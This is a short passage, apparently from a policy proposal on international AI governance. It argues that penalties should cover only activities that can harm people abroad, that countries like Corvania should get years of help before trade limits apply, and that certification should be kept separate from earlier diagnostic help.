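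We would penalise only activities that can seriously harm people abroad, such as running a large data centre without knowing who uses it. How Corvania buys a chatbot for its benefits office is mostly its own concern, and free help should be enough there. Countries should get several years of help before any trade limits apply. The certifier should do its own inspection, without access to the earlier diagnosis. Otherwise a government that asked for help and admitted its weaknesses could end up worse off than one that kept quiet.
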